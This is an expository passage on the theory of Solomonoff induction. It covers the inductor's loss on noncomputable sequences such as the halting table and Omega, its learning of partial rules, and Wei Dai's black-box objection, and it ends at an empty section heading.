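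Let k be the largest number of heavy strings that occurs at infinitely many lengths. Beyond some length N, no length has more than k heavy strings. A program with k and N built in can search until it finds k heavy strings of the same length, for some length greater than N. These are all the heavy strings of that length, and the program can repeat the search to get complete lists at greater and greater lengths.

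Our sequence is one of finitely many infinite sequences whose opening segments are all heavy. Some opening segment s distinguishes it from the others, and we can build s into the program too. Any heavy string that begins with s but later departs from our sequence has heavy continuations only up to some finite length. To find the next bit, the program looks at complete lists of ever longer heavy strings, keeps those that begin with s, and waits until they all agree on that bit. It prints the whole sequence by repeating this for each bit. The proof gives no method for finding k, N or s. They only need to exist, because a program can contain any finite amount of information.

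The same reasoning applies to the coin with bias θ. If the inductor's expected excess loss were bounded, M would have to assign at least a fixed share of its probability to strings whose frequency of heads is close to θ, however narrow the range we allowed. Only a limited number of distinct frequencies can each receive such a share, so a program could single out θ and compute its digits. The excess loss must therefore grow without limit if θ is noncomputable, but Laplace's rule shows that it need not grow faster than the logarithm of the number of tosses.

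### The table of programs that halt

A deterministic source can be noncomputable and still cause very little loss. One example is the halting table, the sequence described earlier that records with a 1 or a 0 whether each program halts. No program can print the whole table, but the inductor loses far less than one bit per entry on average.

The inductor loses far less on the halting sequence, because the entries are closely connected. Suppose we know that exactly 400,000 of the first million programs halt. We can run all million side by side until 400,000 have stopped, and then we know that the others will run forever. This count is therefore enough to determine all million answers. In general, a program that prints the first n entries needs to contain only n and the number of halting programs among the first n. Each number takes about log₂ n bits, so the program's length is about 2 log₂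 n bits plus lower-order terms.

Lattimore and colleagues state the standard result that M gives a string a probability of at least a fixed fraction of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. The inductor's total loss on the first n entries is therefore at most about 2 log₂ n bits, plus lower-order terms for marking where each number ends and a fixed number of bits for the program that does the running. For a million entries, the main term is about 40 bits and the lower-order terms add at most about 17. The average loss per entry approaches zero however large the fixed number is.

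The mixture does this by including a hypothesis for every possible count. The hypothesis with the correct count prints the correct table. If the count is too low, the hypothesis stops waiting too soon and enters zeros for some programs that would have halted later. If the count is too high, it waits forever and prints nothing. The mixture needs semimeasures because some hypotheses print nothing. A computable forecaster could not include every hypothesis in this way, because it would have to determine which ones never print. So if Dai's black box simply answered for each program in turn, M would predict it well despite giving the oracle hypothesis no weight.

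A refinement in Gács's notes roughly halves the bound. We round n up to the next power of two instead of stating it exactly. For a million, that is 2 to the power 20, or 1,048,576. Stating the exponent takes only a few bits, and stating the count of halting programs takes about 20. The inductor's loss on the first million entries cannot exceed its loss on this slightly longer table, so the bound is log₂ n plus lower-order terms.

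The argument works for any enumerable table, meaning one in which a program can eventually confirm every 1 but not necessarily every 0. For some of these tables, the improved bound is nearly the best possible. Kummer (1996), in *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets*, constructed an enumerable table whose first n entries require a program of about 2 log₂ n bits, for infinitely many n. Gács's notes also show that the inductor's loss can be smaller than the shortest program's length by at most roughly log₂ n bits, about the number needed to state n. The inductor must therefore lose about log₂ n bits on Kummer's table at the values of n for which Kummer's result holds.

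Other noncomputable tables cause even less loss. If we place the answers for successive programs at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with zeros in between, the first million bits contain only twenty answers. The count of halting programs among those twenty takes about five bits. Li and Vitányi, in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, mention a sparse sequence like this, in which the noncomputable answers add an amount to the program length that grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of n. We can slow this growth as much as we like by spacing the answers further apart, but the total still grows without bound.

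### What computable forecasters lose on such tables

M's small loss depends on its being noncomputable. Janis Barzdiņš proved the main results about enumerable tables in *Complexity of programs which recognize whether natural numbers not exceeding n belong…* (Barzdiņš 1968), and Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity includes them. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi 2008) quotes two of them. The first is that, given n, a program of about log₂ n bits can print the first n entries of any enumerable table. The second is that for some enumerable table, under every computable time limit, the shortest program that prints the first n entries in time is at least some fixed fraction of n bits long.

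The fraction may depend on the limit, but it is never zero. Even if the limit allows a trillion steps for each entry, or grows faster than any formula used in physics, the shortest program that produces the table within the limit still has a length proportional to n. The unlimited program of log₂ n bits must therefore take longer than any computable limit allows. It takes this long because it has to wait for the last halting program to stop, and nobody can compute in advance how long that will take.

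To turn this into a result about prediction, we can use a forecaster to compress data. A standard method, arithmetic coding, assigns short codes to strings that the forecaster considers probable, and each code is only a bit or two longer than the forecaster's total loss on the string. We decode it by running the forecaster again, step by step, so if the forecaster is computable, the decoding time has a computable limit. If some computable forecaster's total loss on Barzdiņš's table did not grow in proportion to n, its codes would be shorter than the theorem allows. So every computable forecaster loses at least a fixed amount per entry on average, though the amount may differ between forecasters.

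On this table, the inductor outperforms every computable forecaster by a margin that grows without limit. After a million entries, a computable forecaster that loses 0.01 bits per entry has lost 10,000 bits, while the inductor has lost about 20 plus a constant. The regret bound guarantees only that the inductor is not much worse. This gap matters when the inductor is used as a standard for practical methods, because its low loss does not imply that any method we could run would also have low loss.

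A large gap can also appear in a computable world. Daylight and colleagues show that, for any computable time limit, there are computable sequences for which no program shorter than about n/4 bits can produce the first n bits within the limit. Forecasters that meet the limit lose about a quarter of a bit per observation on these sequences, although M's total loss is bounded. A slower program would remove this loss, but on Barzdiņš's table no computable amount of extra time is enough.

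### Omega, where the inductor can only guess

Omega contains the same information as the halting table in a much denser form. It is the sum of 2^−length over all programs that halt, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. Given the first n binary digits of Omega, we can determine which programs of n bits or fewer halt. We approximate Omega from below, as before, until the running total passes the number those digits represent. The total is then less than 2^−n below Omega. Any program of n bits or fewer that halted later would add at least 2^−n and take the total beyond Omega, so every such program still running will run forever.

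Gács uses this in his notes to prove that the digits cannot be compressed. From the first n digits of Omega, a fixed procedure can determine which programs of up to n bits halt, collect their outputs, and find the first string that is not among them. No program of n bits or fewer prints that string. But if a much shorter program could print the digits, we could combine it with the procedure to get a program of at most n bits that prints the string, which is a contradiction. So the shortest program for the first n digits is at most a constant number of bits shorter than n.

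Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, a long essay on free will and physics, used this to prove that the universal predictor fails on Omega. Suppose that M gave the first n digits of Omega a probability L times as large as a fair coin does, or L/2ⁿ. The probabilities of all n-bit strings add up to at most one, so no more than 2ⁿ/L of them can have a probability that high. A program that keeps improving its lower estimates of M will find these strings in some order, and the digits of Omega will be, say, the j-th to appear. To specify the digits, we can therefore give j and n. Stating j takes n − log₂ L bits and stating n takes about log₂ n, for a total of

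$$n-\log_2 L+\log_2 n$$

bits plus a constant. If L were much larger than n, this would be far below n, and the digits would have a shorter description than is possible. So L is at most about n.

The inductor's total loss on the first million digits is thus at least about 999,980 bits, less a constant. Forecasting one half every time would lose exactly a million bits. A theorem in Gács's notes removes the logarithmic term from this bound. On any sequence that is random with respect to a fair coin, as Omega is, M's total loss on the first n digits stays within a constant of n bits, so the inductor never beats the one-half forecast by more than a fixed number of bits, however many digits it sees. This failure does not require an adversary, since Omega is not defined by reversing M's forecasts.

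Aaronson's bound also applies to the coin whose bias switches between 0.9 and 0.1. Each flip agrees with the corresponding digit of Omega with probability 0.9 and reverses it with probability 0.1. The probability that M gives to the first n flips can be averaged over all possible patterns of reversals. Because the reversals have a computable law, this average defines another lower semicomputable semimeasure, which assigns probabilities to the digits of Omega. M dominates this semimeasure, so the semimeasure cannot give the first n digits much more than n/2ⁿ. The logarithm is concave, so the inductor's average loss on the flips is at least minus the logarithm of this average probability, and is therefore close to n bits. The informed forecaster loses 0.469n bits, so the inductor's excess loss is about 0.53 bits per flip.

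### Why the packing matters

The halting table and Omega are equivalent as oracles. A program that can look up either one can compute the other, but it may have to look up a very different number of entries. The first twenty digits of Omega determine whether each program of up to twenty bits halts, which gives the first million entries of a table that lists the programs by length. Those million entries contain roughly the same information as the twenty digits. The inductor loses about 20 bits on the twenty digits and, apart from lower-order terms, about 20 bits on the million entries. It loses about the same amount per new piece of noncomputable information in both cases, but Omega supplies a new piece with every digit, while new pieces become exponentially rare in the table.

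A noncomputable source that would make a more powerful oracle therefore doesn't necessarily cause more loss. *Kolmogorov complexity and computably enumerable sets* (Barmpalias and Li, 2011) reports Frank Stephan's result that there are enumerable tables from which a program could solve the entire halting problem, although specifying their first n entries takes hardly more bits than specifying n alone. The excess can be made to grow more slowly than any function in a very wide class. Predicting the next entry requires almost none of the information these tables contain about the halting problem.

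The loss can also be small when the sequence is not enumerable. Daylight and colleagues take a nearly incompressible sequence and insert 2 to the power i zeros after its i-th bit, so the first n bits of the new sequence contain only about log₂ n bits of the original. If Omega is diluted this way, a million observations contain about twenty of its digits. A computable forecaster with the spacing built in can assign probability one half at the positions of those digits and predict the zeros with certainty. It then loses about 20 bits, and the inductor loses at most a constant more. The computable forecaster does nearly as well as M here, which no computable forecaster could do on Barzdiņš's table.

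The counting trick works for the ordinary halting table because we can confirm each halting entry by running the corresponding program, but it does not work for undiluted Omega. Li and Vitányi observe that the table of Omega's digits is not enumerable, although a halting oracle could decide every entry. Knowing that 500,000 of the first million digits are ones does not tell us where they are, because no program can find the ones and confirm them one at a time.

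The same obstacle arises for the halting table of programs that can consult a halting oracle. The oracle cannot decide whether these programs themselves halt. Some of them look up one digit of Omega and halt only if it is 1. Suppose every tenth entry in the table belongs to such a program, with the digits taken in order. The first million entries then contain 100,000 digits of Omega, and no ordinary program much shorter than 100,000 bits can print them all. The ordinary inductor must lose at least about a tenth of a bit per entry, for ever. Knowing how many of the programs halt would not help it, since it would need the oracle to run them. An inductor that mixed hypotheses with access to the halting oracle could use the count, and would lose only about log₂ n bits on the first n entries. It would face the same difficulty on a table of programs that can consult a stronger oracle.

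## Learning the regular parts of a noncomputable stream

A stream can be noncomputable in some places and regular in others. Suppose the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit copies the odd bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. If the odd bits are the digits of Omega, no computable forecaster can get appreciably more than half of them right, but the even bits are easy to predict. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, remarked that every child would soon predict the even bits perfectly, and listed as an open problem whether the ideal inductor would too.

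Ordinary classification has the same structure. A program that reads handwriting receives an image, names the character, and then learns the right answer. The rule that connects images to characters may be fairly simple even if no one can write down a law governing which images appear. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films, where the rule is simple but any realistic distribution over films is very complex. If we write inputs and labels into one stream, the labels are the regular part.

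If the odd bits come from a fair coin, the coin and the copying rule together form a computable law, so the convergence theorem applies. The difficulty arises only when the odd bits follow no computable law.

### Why the regret bound leaves the question open

A short program can assign probability one half to each odd bit and certainty to each copy. It loses exactly one bit per pair, and the inductor's regret against it is bounded. But gains on the odd bits can again offset losses on the copies. If the inductor gave a probability of 5/8 to each odd bit that occurred and 4/5 to each copy, its regret would be zero, since 5/8 × 4/5 = 1/2, yet it would give the wrong even bit a 20% chance forever. Such gains are possible because the odd bits are arbitrary and may happen to be the ones to which the inductor gives the higher probability.

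M's dominance does not guarantee a bound on the inductor's regret against a hybrid forecaster that repeats the inductor's own forecasts on the odd bits and predicts the copies on the even bits with certainty. Such a bound would limit the inductor's loss on the even bits alone, because both forecasters lose the same amount on the odd bits. M dominates only lower semicomputable semimeasures, and the hybrid need not be one. The inductor's forecast is a ratio of two probabilities that a program can approximate only from below. When the estimate of the denominator rises, the estimate of the forecast falls, so no program can approximate the forecast from below.

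Any computable semimeasure is the product of a computable part that forecasts only odd bits and a computable part that forecasts only even bits. Lower semicomputable semimeasures do not always split in this way. In *Asymmetry of the Kolmogorov complexity of online predicting odd and even bits*, Bauwens (2013) constructed a sequence on which such a semimeasure outperforms the best separate predictors for odd and even bits by about 0.415 bits per pair, apart from a constant. We therefore cannot treat M as two independent forecasters that each have their own regret bound.

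### Normalized and unnormalized forecasts

The inductor's probabilities for the two possible next bits, M(x0)/M(x) and M(x1)/M(x), can add up to less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Solomonoff preferred to normalize the forecasts by dividing by the total for the two continuations:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

If M assigns probability 0.30 to the next bit being 1 and 0.01 to it being 0, the remaining 0.69 is the probability that the stream ends. Normalizing these two probabilities gives forecasts of about 0.97 and 0.03. Normalization never lowers the probability of a bit, so the regret bound still holds.

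Most results about M are the same with or without normalization, but Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalization matters for the copying stream. Their positive theorem concerns total computable rules, which are programs that halt on every history and either predict the next bit or make no prediction. If all of a rule's predictions about a stream are correct, the normalized probability of the predicted bits converges to one, whatever the other bits are. The unnormalized probability can fail to converge to one even for the copied bits.

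The proof of this failure starts by constructing strings after which M assigns a low probability to the stream continuing. For a given number n, a program builds a string bit by bit while improving its lower estimates of M. Whenever its estimate for one of the two possible continuations exceeds 2^(−n), it appends the other bit. Each step rules out at least 2^(−n) of the probability, so the process ends after at most 2^n steps. Neither continuation of the final string has a probability above 2^(−n), but the string has a much higher probability, at least about 1/n², because n is enough to determine it. For n = 20, ignoring constants, M gives the stream a less than 0.001 chance of continuing after this string.

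We can join such strings, with larger and larger n, into one infinite sequence that contains infinitely many of these near-endings. Doubling every bit turns it into a copying stream. At the corresponding points, a fixed share of M's probability belongs to programs that print the odd bit and then stop, so the unnormalized forecast for the copy keeps falling short of one by at least a fixed amount. The forecast also never falls below some positive number, and the missing probability is assigned to the stream ending rather than to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think this failure occurs for some universal mixtures and not for others.

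This defect is mild, because anyone who knows that another bit is coming can normalize the inductor's forecasts. The rest of this section uses the normalized forecasts.

### Why the wrong bit becomes improbable

After a history x for which the rule predicts the next bit correctly, the inductor's error is the probability it gives to the wrong bit. To show that this error shrinks, Lattimore and colleagues compare the programs that print x followed by the wrong bit with those that print x followed by the right one.

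The universal machine behind M reads coin flips as its program. We can run all programs side by side and cut off each one's output at the first bit that breaks the rule. We can compute this check because the rule always halts. After the cut, the output is a finite string that reading more flips cannot change. If one program is the beginning of another, both end up with the same string, so we can drop the longer one. None of the remaining programs is the beginning of another, so they form a prefix-free set and behave like programs that print a single finite string and halt.

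Let m(y) be the probability that a randomly chosen program of this halting kind prints exactly y. Up to a constant factor, it is 2 to the power −K(y), where K(y) is the length of the shortest such program. M(y) also counts the programs that print y and carry on. But when y ends with a violation of the rule, the cutting argument shows that M(y) is at most a constant times m(y). Flipping the last bit of a program's output takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so m gives the right and wrong continuations of x about the same probability. If y is now x followed by the right bit, it follows that

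$$\text{error after }x\ \le\ \text{constant}\times\frac{m(y)}{M(y)}$$

The last step is a theorem that m(y)/M(y) tends to zero as y runs through the opening segments of any infinite sequence. This is easy to check for a sequence of zeros. M gives every opening segment at least a fixed positive probability, because one program prints all of them. The probabilities m gives to these segments add up to at most one, so they tend to zero. The theorem covers one infinite sequence at a time, and no single rate of convergence holds for all strings. Andreev and Kumok (2014), in *The sum $2^{KM(x)-K(x)}$ over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*, note that the ratio does not tend to zero for the strings 1, 01, 001 and so on, which are not opening segments of a single sequence.

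Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved this last theorem in an unpublished 2010 note, which Lattimore and colleagues cited as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, so they proved the convergence result another way, which also gave numerical bounds.

### Rules that may never halt

A second theorem by Lattimore and colleagues no longer requires the rule to halt on every history, only on those that the actual stream passes through. The proof then discards a program's output only after confirming that the rule has halted on each earlier part of the output and that the next bit breaks the rule. This still discards every wrong continuation of the actual stream, because the rule halts on every history along that stream.

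They suspect that the result fails for rules that decline to predict by never halting. On the halting table, one such rule runs the n-th program and predicts a 1 if that program halts. The rule is never wrong and eventually predicts every 1, but it gives no answer at the zeros. The proof fails for such rules because no program can determine in general where a string first violates one. That would require determining whether the rule would eventually have made a prediction at an earlier point.

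The inductor still does well on this sequence overall. As the counting argument showed, its total loss on the first million entries is about 20 bits, apart from lower-order terms and a constant, so it can give the correct entry a probability of one half or less only about 20 times. But the bound grows with the length of the table, so it does not prove that the probability the inductor gives to the ones converges to one. Whether convergence holds for all rules of this kind is an open question.

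### How fast the errors shrink

For a total computable rule with a k-bit program, Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the sum of the errors raised to any power γ greater than 1, over all the bits that the rule fixes:

$$\sum_t e_t^{\,\gamma}\ \le\ C\,k^{2\gamma}\,2^{\gamma k}$$

Here e_t is the error on the t-th fixed bit, and C depends on γ but not on the rule. The total is finite, so the errors tend to zero, but the bound is very weak in practice. With γ = 2, it is about 10 billion times C for a 10-bit rule and about 10 to the power 68 for a 100-bit rule. By comparison, the expected sum of squared errors for a computable law with a 10-bit program is at most about 3.5, apart from a constant. This is half the total in the convergence theorem, which counts the squared gap once for each of the two possible bits. Nobody knows whether the new bound has to grow exponentially with the length of the rule.

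A much better bound holds for classifiers that assign one of two labels to each input and run within a fixed computable time limit. For a classifier k bits long, the sum of squared errors is at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴, where the constant depends on the time limit. For a 100-bit classifier, this is about 2 billion times the constant. Both bounds guarantee learning even when an adversary chooses the inputs, but neither guarantees it within a realistic amount of data.

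The plain sum of the errors behaves differently. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares, about 1.64, while their plain sum reaches 14.4 after a million terms and keeps growing. For a computable sequence, the inductor's plain sum is at most about 0.69k plus a constant. For a computable rule in an otherwise arbitrary stream, Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it need not stay bounded. They construct a rule and infinitely many strings on which the sum is at least a constant times

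$$\frac{\log N}{(\log\log N)^2}$$

where N is the string's length. This grows very slowly. Leaving the constant aside, the expression is about 1 for a million bits, and it reaches 10 only at a length of around 2 to the power 1,024. Their upper bound for the same sum is proportional to (log N)²(log log N)², with a factor that is again exponential in k.

A similar result holds for classification, even when every label is zero. A suitable choice of inputs can make the total error on the labels exceed any limit.

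On such streams, the inductor's log loss on the regular bits also grows without bound. But its total regret is still bounded against the simple forecaster that assigns one half to the free bits and follows the rule on the others, so its log loss on the free bits must be lower than that forecaster's by nearly as much as its loss on the regular bits. The trade-off that the regret bound allows therefore does occur, although the theorem rules out the permanent 20% error in the earlier example.

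### The game behind the bounds

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok introduced and that Bauwens and Kuznetsov adapted. The board is the infinite binary tree, where each node is a finite string that branches into its two continuations. Alice puts weights on nodes, up to a total of 1. Bob sends at most one unit of water down from the top, and at every node the total flow out cannot exceed the flow in. The players take turns, and Alice can only increase her weights and Bob his flows. For a chosen power γ, Alice tries to find a branch along which the sum of (weight/flow)^γ exceeds some target, and Bob tries to prevent this.

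Alice's weight at a node represents the probability that the stream breaks the rule just after that string. Bob's flow represents the probability that the stream reaches the node and keeps obeying the rule. The ratio is the forecasting error. When a program approximates probabilities from below, its estimates also only increase, so they can serve as moves in the game.

The upper bound on the errors comes from having Alice ignore Bob and play M's increasing estimates for the violations, while Bob answers with a computable winning strategy. Bob's flow is then a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M dominates it. M therefore assigns the lawful continuations at least a fixed fraction of Bob's flow, which limits M's errors. The fraction is about 2^(−k) because Bob's strategy depends on the rule, and this gives the bound its exponential factor.

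In a simple version of the game, Alice wins if C nodes on a single branch all have a ratio above 1/C. When such a chain appears, Bob sends just enough extra water through it, an amount d, to bring one of the ratios down to 1/C. Before the move, the weight on each of the C nodes exceeded 1/C of Bob's flow through it by at least d/C, so the move uses up at least d of Alice's weight. She has only one unit of weight, so Bob never needs more than one unit of water.

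For the full game, Bob defends the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at once. He acts at the threshold 2^(−i) only on chains of i(i + 1)2^i nodes, which by the same accounting takes at most 1/(i(i + 1)) of his water. These shares add up to one. On any branch, the ratios between 2^(−i) and twice that then contribute less than 4i(i + 1)/2^i to the sum of squares. These contributions total at most 32 over all thresholds, and Bob makes a further adjustment for the few nodes whose ratio exceeds one. The corresponding contribution to the plain sum is 2i(i + 1), which grows with i, so the argument does not bound that sum. Bob's strategy also proves the unpublished theorem about m and M, because Alice can use the values of m as her weights.

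For classifiers with a time limit, Bob can avoid the factor of 2^k by playing against all k-bit classifiers at once. On each input, he follows the label that most of the remaining classifiers give, which sorts the classifiers into groups. A classifier that disagrees with the majority moves to a group at most half as large, so it can disagree only about k times. The time limit matters because it lets a program list all the classifiers without waiting for one that never halts.

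The lower bound reverses the roles, so Bob blindly plays M's estimates and Alice plays a winning strategy. Andreev and Kumok give an example of how she can get a sum above 1 by holding some weight back. She starts by putting 1/4 on each of the strings 0 and 00.

- If Bob sends less than 1/2 to 0, both ratios exceed 1/2 and their sum exceeds 1.
- If he sends more than 1/2 to 0, less than 1/2 remains for the string 1. Alice puts her remaining 1/2 there and gets a ratio above 1.
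- If he sends exactly 1/2 to 0, he must send all of it on to 00 to keep the sum at 1. Alice then puts her remaining 1/2 on 01, where Bob can never send more than 1/2. Even if he later raises the flow to 0 as far as possible, the sum along this branch is at least 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

If Alice had placed all her weight at the start, Bob could have divided the water in proportion to it and kept every sum at or below 1. She can make a sum exceed any target by repeating the trick inside smaller and smaller parts of the tree, but the length of the strings grows exponentially with the target, so the errors grow only about as fast as log N.

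### Predictors designed for partial rules

Learning is slow partly because M has to forecast the inputs as well as the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also consider a universal mixture that takes the inputs as given and forecasts only the labels. If the classifier has a k-bit program, the sum of this mixture's errors is at most about 0.69k plus a constant, whatever the inputs. The ordinary proof works again because the inputs add nothing to the loss. But someone must mark in advance which parts of the stream are labels, whereas with M this has to be learned from the data.

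Research on expert advice includes experts that predict only in some rounds. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) bounds the learner's regret against each of these "specialist" experts over only the rounds in which that expert predicts. The post *Subsequence Induction (draft)* applies the same idea to programs with limited running time. When a program makes no prediction, the algorithm substitutes the mixture's forecast. The same hybrid forecaster failed for M, but it works here because the mixture is computable and competes only with programs faster than itself.

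*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a prediction market to handle any countable list of partial rules. Imaginary gamblers bet against the forecasts, which are set so that the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit. The forecasts must converge to the copying rule, because otherwise a gambler who bets on it would make unlimited profits. This works even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing the free bits.

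*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) makes the hybrid comparison legitimate with a reflective oracle, which lets hypotheses use the predictor's own forecasts. The oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult it. In borderline cases it may answer at random, which avoids the contradiction in the halting proof. With this oracle, the expected sum of squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length of the rule's program, plus a constant. The result also covers rules that fix only the probability of a bit. It is still unknown whether the ordinary inductor converges on such rules.

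### Noncomputable observations as inputs

In the copying stream, one device prints the digits of Omega, and a second device repeats each digit immediately after the first prints it. The inductor cannot predict the first device, but it learns that the second copies the first. Over a million digits from each, it therefore loses about a million bits instead of two million, up to a constant. The same holds if the second device lags a thousand digits behind or prints the opposite digits, because a total computable rule still determines its digits from those already printed.

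A predictor can also use observations as inputs to a longer calculation. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a stream that lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. Every listed program prints something, although no program can decide in general whether a given program will. The rule is to run each program and predict the first bit it prints. This may run forever on programs that are not in the stream, but it halts on every history that occurs, so the second theorem applies and the inductor learns the rule, even if no program could have generated the list.

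In a less obvious case, two devices print the halting probabilities of different programming languages. The two sequences of digits differ, and each is incompressible. But the digits of the first number determine which programs halt in the first language, including programs that search for evidence that the second number exceeds a given fraction. About n + 2 log₂ n digits of the first number, plus a constant, are enough to work out n digits of the second. So if the first device prints two digits for every one from the second, a rule can compute each new digit of the second from some point on. An inductor that saw only the second device would lose about one bit per digit, but one that sees both can predict the second device's digits with a probability approaching one.

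This rule halts only because it is given digits of the true halting probability. Given a slightly larger number, it would run forever, because the running total would never pass that number. The second theorem covers the rule, but the bounds of Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not, because those bounds apply only if a program can decide for every string whether it obeys the rule. Eventual learning is therefore guaranteed, but we have no estimate of how long it takes.

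The answers of a device like Dai's black box can serve as inputs in the same way. Suppose the stream contains a program, the box's answer about whether it halts, and then a bit that is the program's first output bit if it halts and zero if it does not. (Assume every program that halts prints something.) A rule can predict the last bit by running the program if the box answered yes and predicting zero if it answered no. If the answers are always true, the rule halts on every actual history, and the inductor learns to predict the last bit. It can do so without giving any weight to the hypothesis that the box is an oracle.

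If the box made a finite number of mistakes, a longer rule could list them as exceptions. If it kept making mistakes forever, the theorems might no longer apply, since a false yes could leave the rule running forever. Suppose instead that the second of two Omega devices randomly reverses one digit in ten. A computable forecaster that gives each repeated digit a probability of 0.9 loses one bit per digit from the first device and an average of about 0.47 bits per digit from the second. The regret bound keeps the inductor's total loss close to this, but nobody has proved that its forecasts for the second device converge to 0.9.

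The theorems also apply only to noncomputable values that have already appeared in the stream, and do not cover the box's answers. A rule that tried to predict those answers by running each program would never finish when the right answer is no, and Lattimore and colleagues suspect that convergence fails for such rules.

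## The black box that seems to solve the halting problem

The ideal inductor can learn to use an oracle's answers once they appear in its data, but it cannot consider the hypothesis that an oracle produced them. Wei Dai based the best-known objection to Solomonoff's theory on this limitation. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagined an advanced alien civilisation that contacts Earth and says that some fundamental physical laws are noncomputable. The aliens say they can build black boxes that answer any halting question, one per hour. They give Earth one box for free and offer to sell more at a reasonable price, but nobody may open a box to see how it works.

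Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no sign that the aliens are lying. Many people are ready to buy boxes for their families, but an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its prior is a version of Solomonoff's that gives halting oracles probability zero, so it concludes that the sample answered every question correctly by chance.

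Harvey Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, had already discussed a similar device from "hyperaliens", mainly to ask when its answers could count as mathematical proof. Dai used the black box to argue that Solomonoff's theory of induction leaves out part of what we ordinarily mean by learning from experience, because some observations would lead people to stop denying that noncomputable phenomena exist. Dai then asked whether any formal theory could do better.

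### Stronger priors have the same gap

Building the mixture from programs that may consult a halting oracle would give the box a positive weight, but Dai rejected this repair because it only moves the problem up a level. The halting proof also applies to programs with an oracle, so none of them can decide, in every case, whether a program with the same oracle halts. If the aliens came back with a box that answered these harder questions, the enlarged mixture would give that box zero weight. Hal Finney, replying to Dai, saw no natural place to stop and wrote that it would be absurd to accept infinities up to some arbitrary level and dismiss the next one as mysticism.

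The regress also affects forecasters. If a program with some oracle can compute a forecaster's probabilities, another program with the same oracle can compute a sequence in which each outcome is the one the forecaster rated least likely. Sterkenburg concludes that moving to stronger oracles never yields a forecaster that is universal for its level and also belongs to that level.

Dai had earlier proposed skipping the hierarchy of oracles. Solomonoff's prior gives more probability to objects with short programs, whereas Dai's would give more to objects with short descriptions in the language of set theory, in which mathematicians can define almost everything they study. Each description of length l would add a^(−l) to an object's probability, where a is the number of symbols in the language, so a ten-symbol description in a 20-symbol language would add about one part in ten trillion. To keep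 the total finite, the descriptions need some restriction, for example that none is the beginning of another. Set theory can define the list of programs that halt, and the corresponding lists for programs with oracles, so all these boxes would have positive probability.

By the time of the 2005 post, Dai had found a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true. This prior also assigns that device probability zero, because it has no finite description in the language of set theory. Dai's 2012 post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* traces this kind of failure to a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Suppose a language rich enough to encode its own sentences could also define which of them are true. We could then write a sentence in that language equivalent to "this sentence is not true". It would be true exactly if it were not, so the language cannot contain such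 a definition.

A commenter on the 2012 post doubted that the device was conceivable, since one could ask it whether it was about to answer "no" to that question. Dai replied that the device answers only questions about a fixed logic, not about the universe that contains it. The reply works because none of the sentences the device evaluates refer to the device itself. Describing a universe that contained it would require a richer language, which would have its own truth device.

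Another commenter asked how the set-theoretic prior would treat the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai answered that the description adds to the probability of whichever number is correct, even though we may have no way to find out which. This prior is therefore much less practical than Solomonoff's, which a program can approximate from below.

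### A version without aliens

In 2009 Dai gave a more general argument based on Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases like "the smallest number that nobody can define in under twelve words". For any probability distribution P over objects, let x be the first object, in some fixed order, whose probability under P is less than 1/3↑↑↑3. The number 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion threes. The phrase that picks out x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x far more probability than P does. The same argument works for every P, so no distribution seems to favour all short descriptions.

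Abram Demski questioned the premise that the length of an object's description should determine its probability. Dai's second version doesn't rely on that premise. For each n, let xₙ be the first object to which P gives a probability less than 1/3↑↑↑n. Define a new distribution that gives xₙ the probability 1/3ⁿ and scales down P's probabilities for everything else so that the total is one. At n = 3, the new distribution gives 1/27 to an object to which P gives less than 1/3↑↑↑3, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows without limit as n increases. P therefore does not dominate the new distribution, even though defining the new distribution takes only a few more words than defining P.

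This shows that no definable prior can dominate all definable priors, but not that any particular prior forecasts badly. One commenter on the 2012 post objected that Berry's phrase gives no way to compute x, so it need not count as a description. Dai asked how we could be sure that no noncomputable physics would let someone build a device that finds x. The argument's practical force, like the story of the box, therefore depends on the possibility of such physics.

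### The believer inside the mixture

Yudkowsky's general answer, that the mixture contains every computable way of reasoning about the world, applies to the box. Someone who tests the box and comes to trust it must use some mental procedure to forecast its next answer. If that procedure is computable, a forecaster in the mixture applies it to the same past answers the person saw, and the inductor gives that forecaster more weight as its forecasts succeed.

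Critics of this reply said that the inductor would predict the believer's announcement that the box is right but still treat the believer as mistaken, because predicting a statement is not the same as believing it. This would be fair if the inductor's data were the believer's announcements, but its data are the box's answers. The mixture includes the believer's program as a forecaster of those answers. If the program gives each answer a probability of 0.99 and a rival gives it 0.5, each answer nearly doubles the program's weight relative to the rival's, and the inductor's probability moves towards 0.99.

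The critics are right, though, that the inductor adopts the believer's forecasts without the reason for them. The believer's program may store the sentence "this box is an oracle" in its memory, but Bayes' rule uses only the probabilities that the program outputs. A sceptic's program with the same probabilities would gain weight at the same rate.

### Imitations that work up to some size

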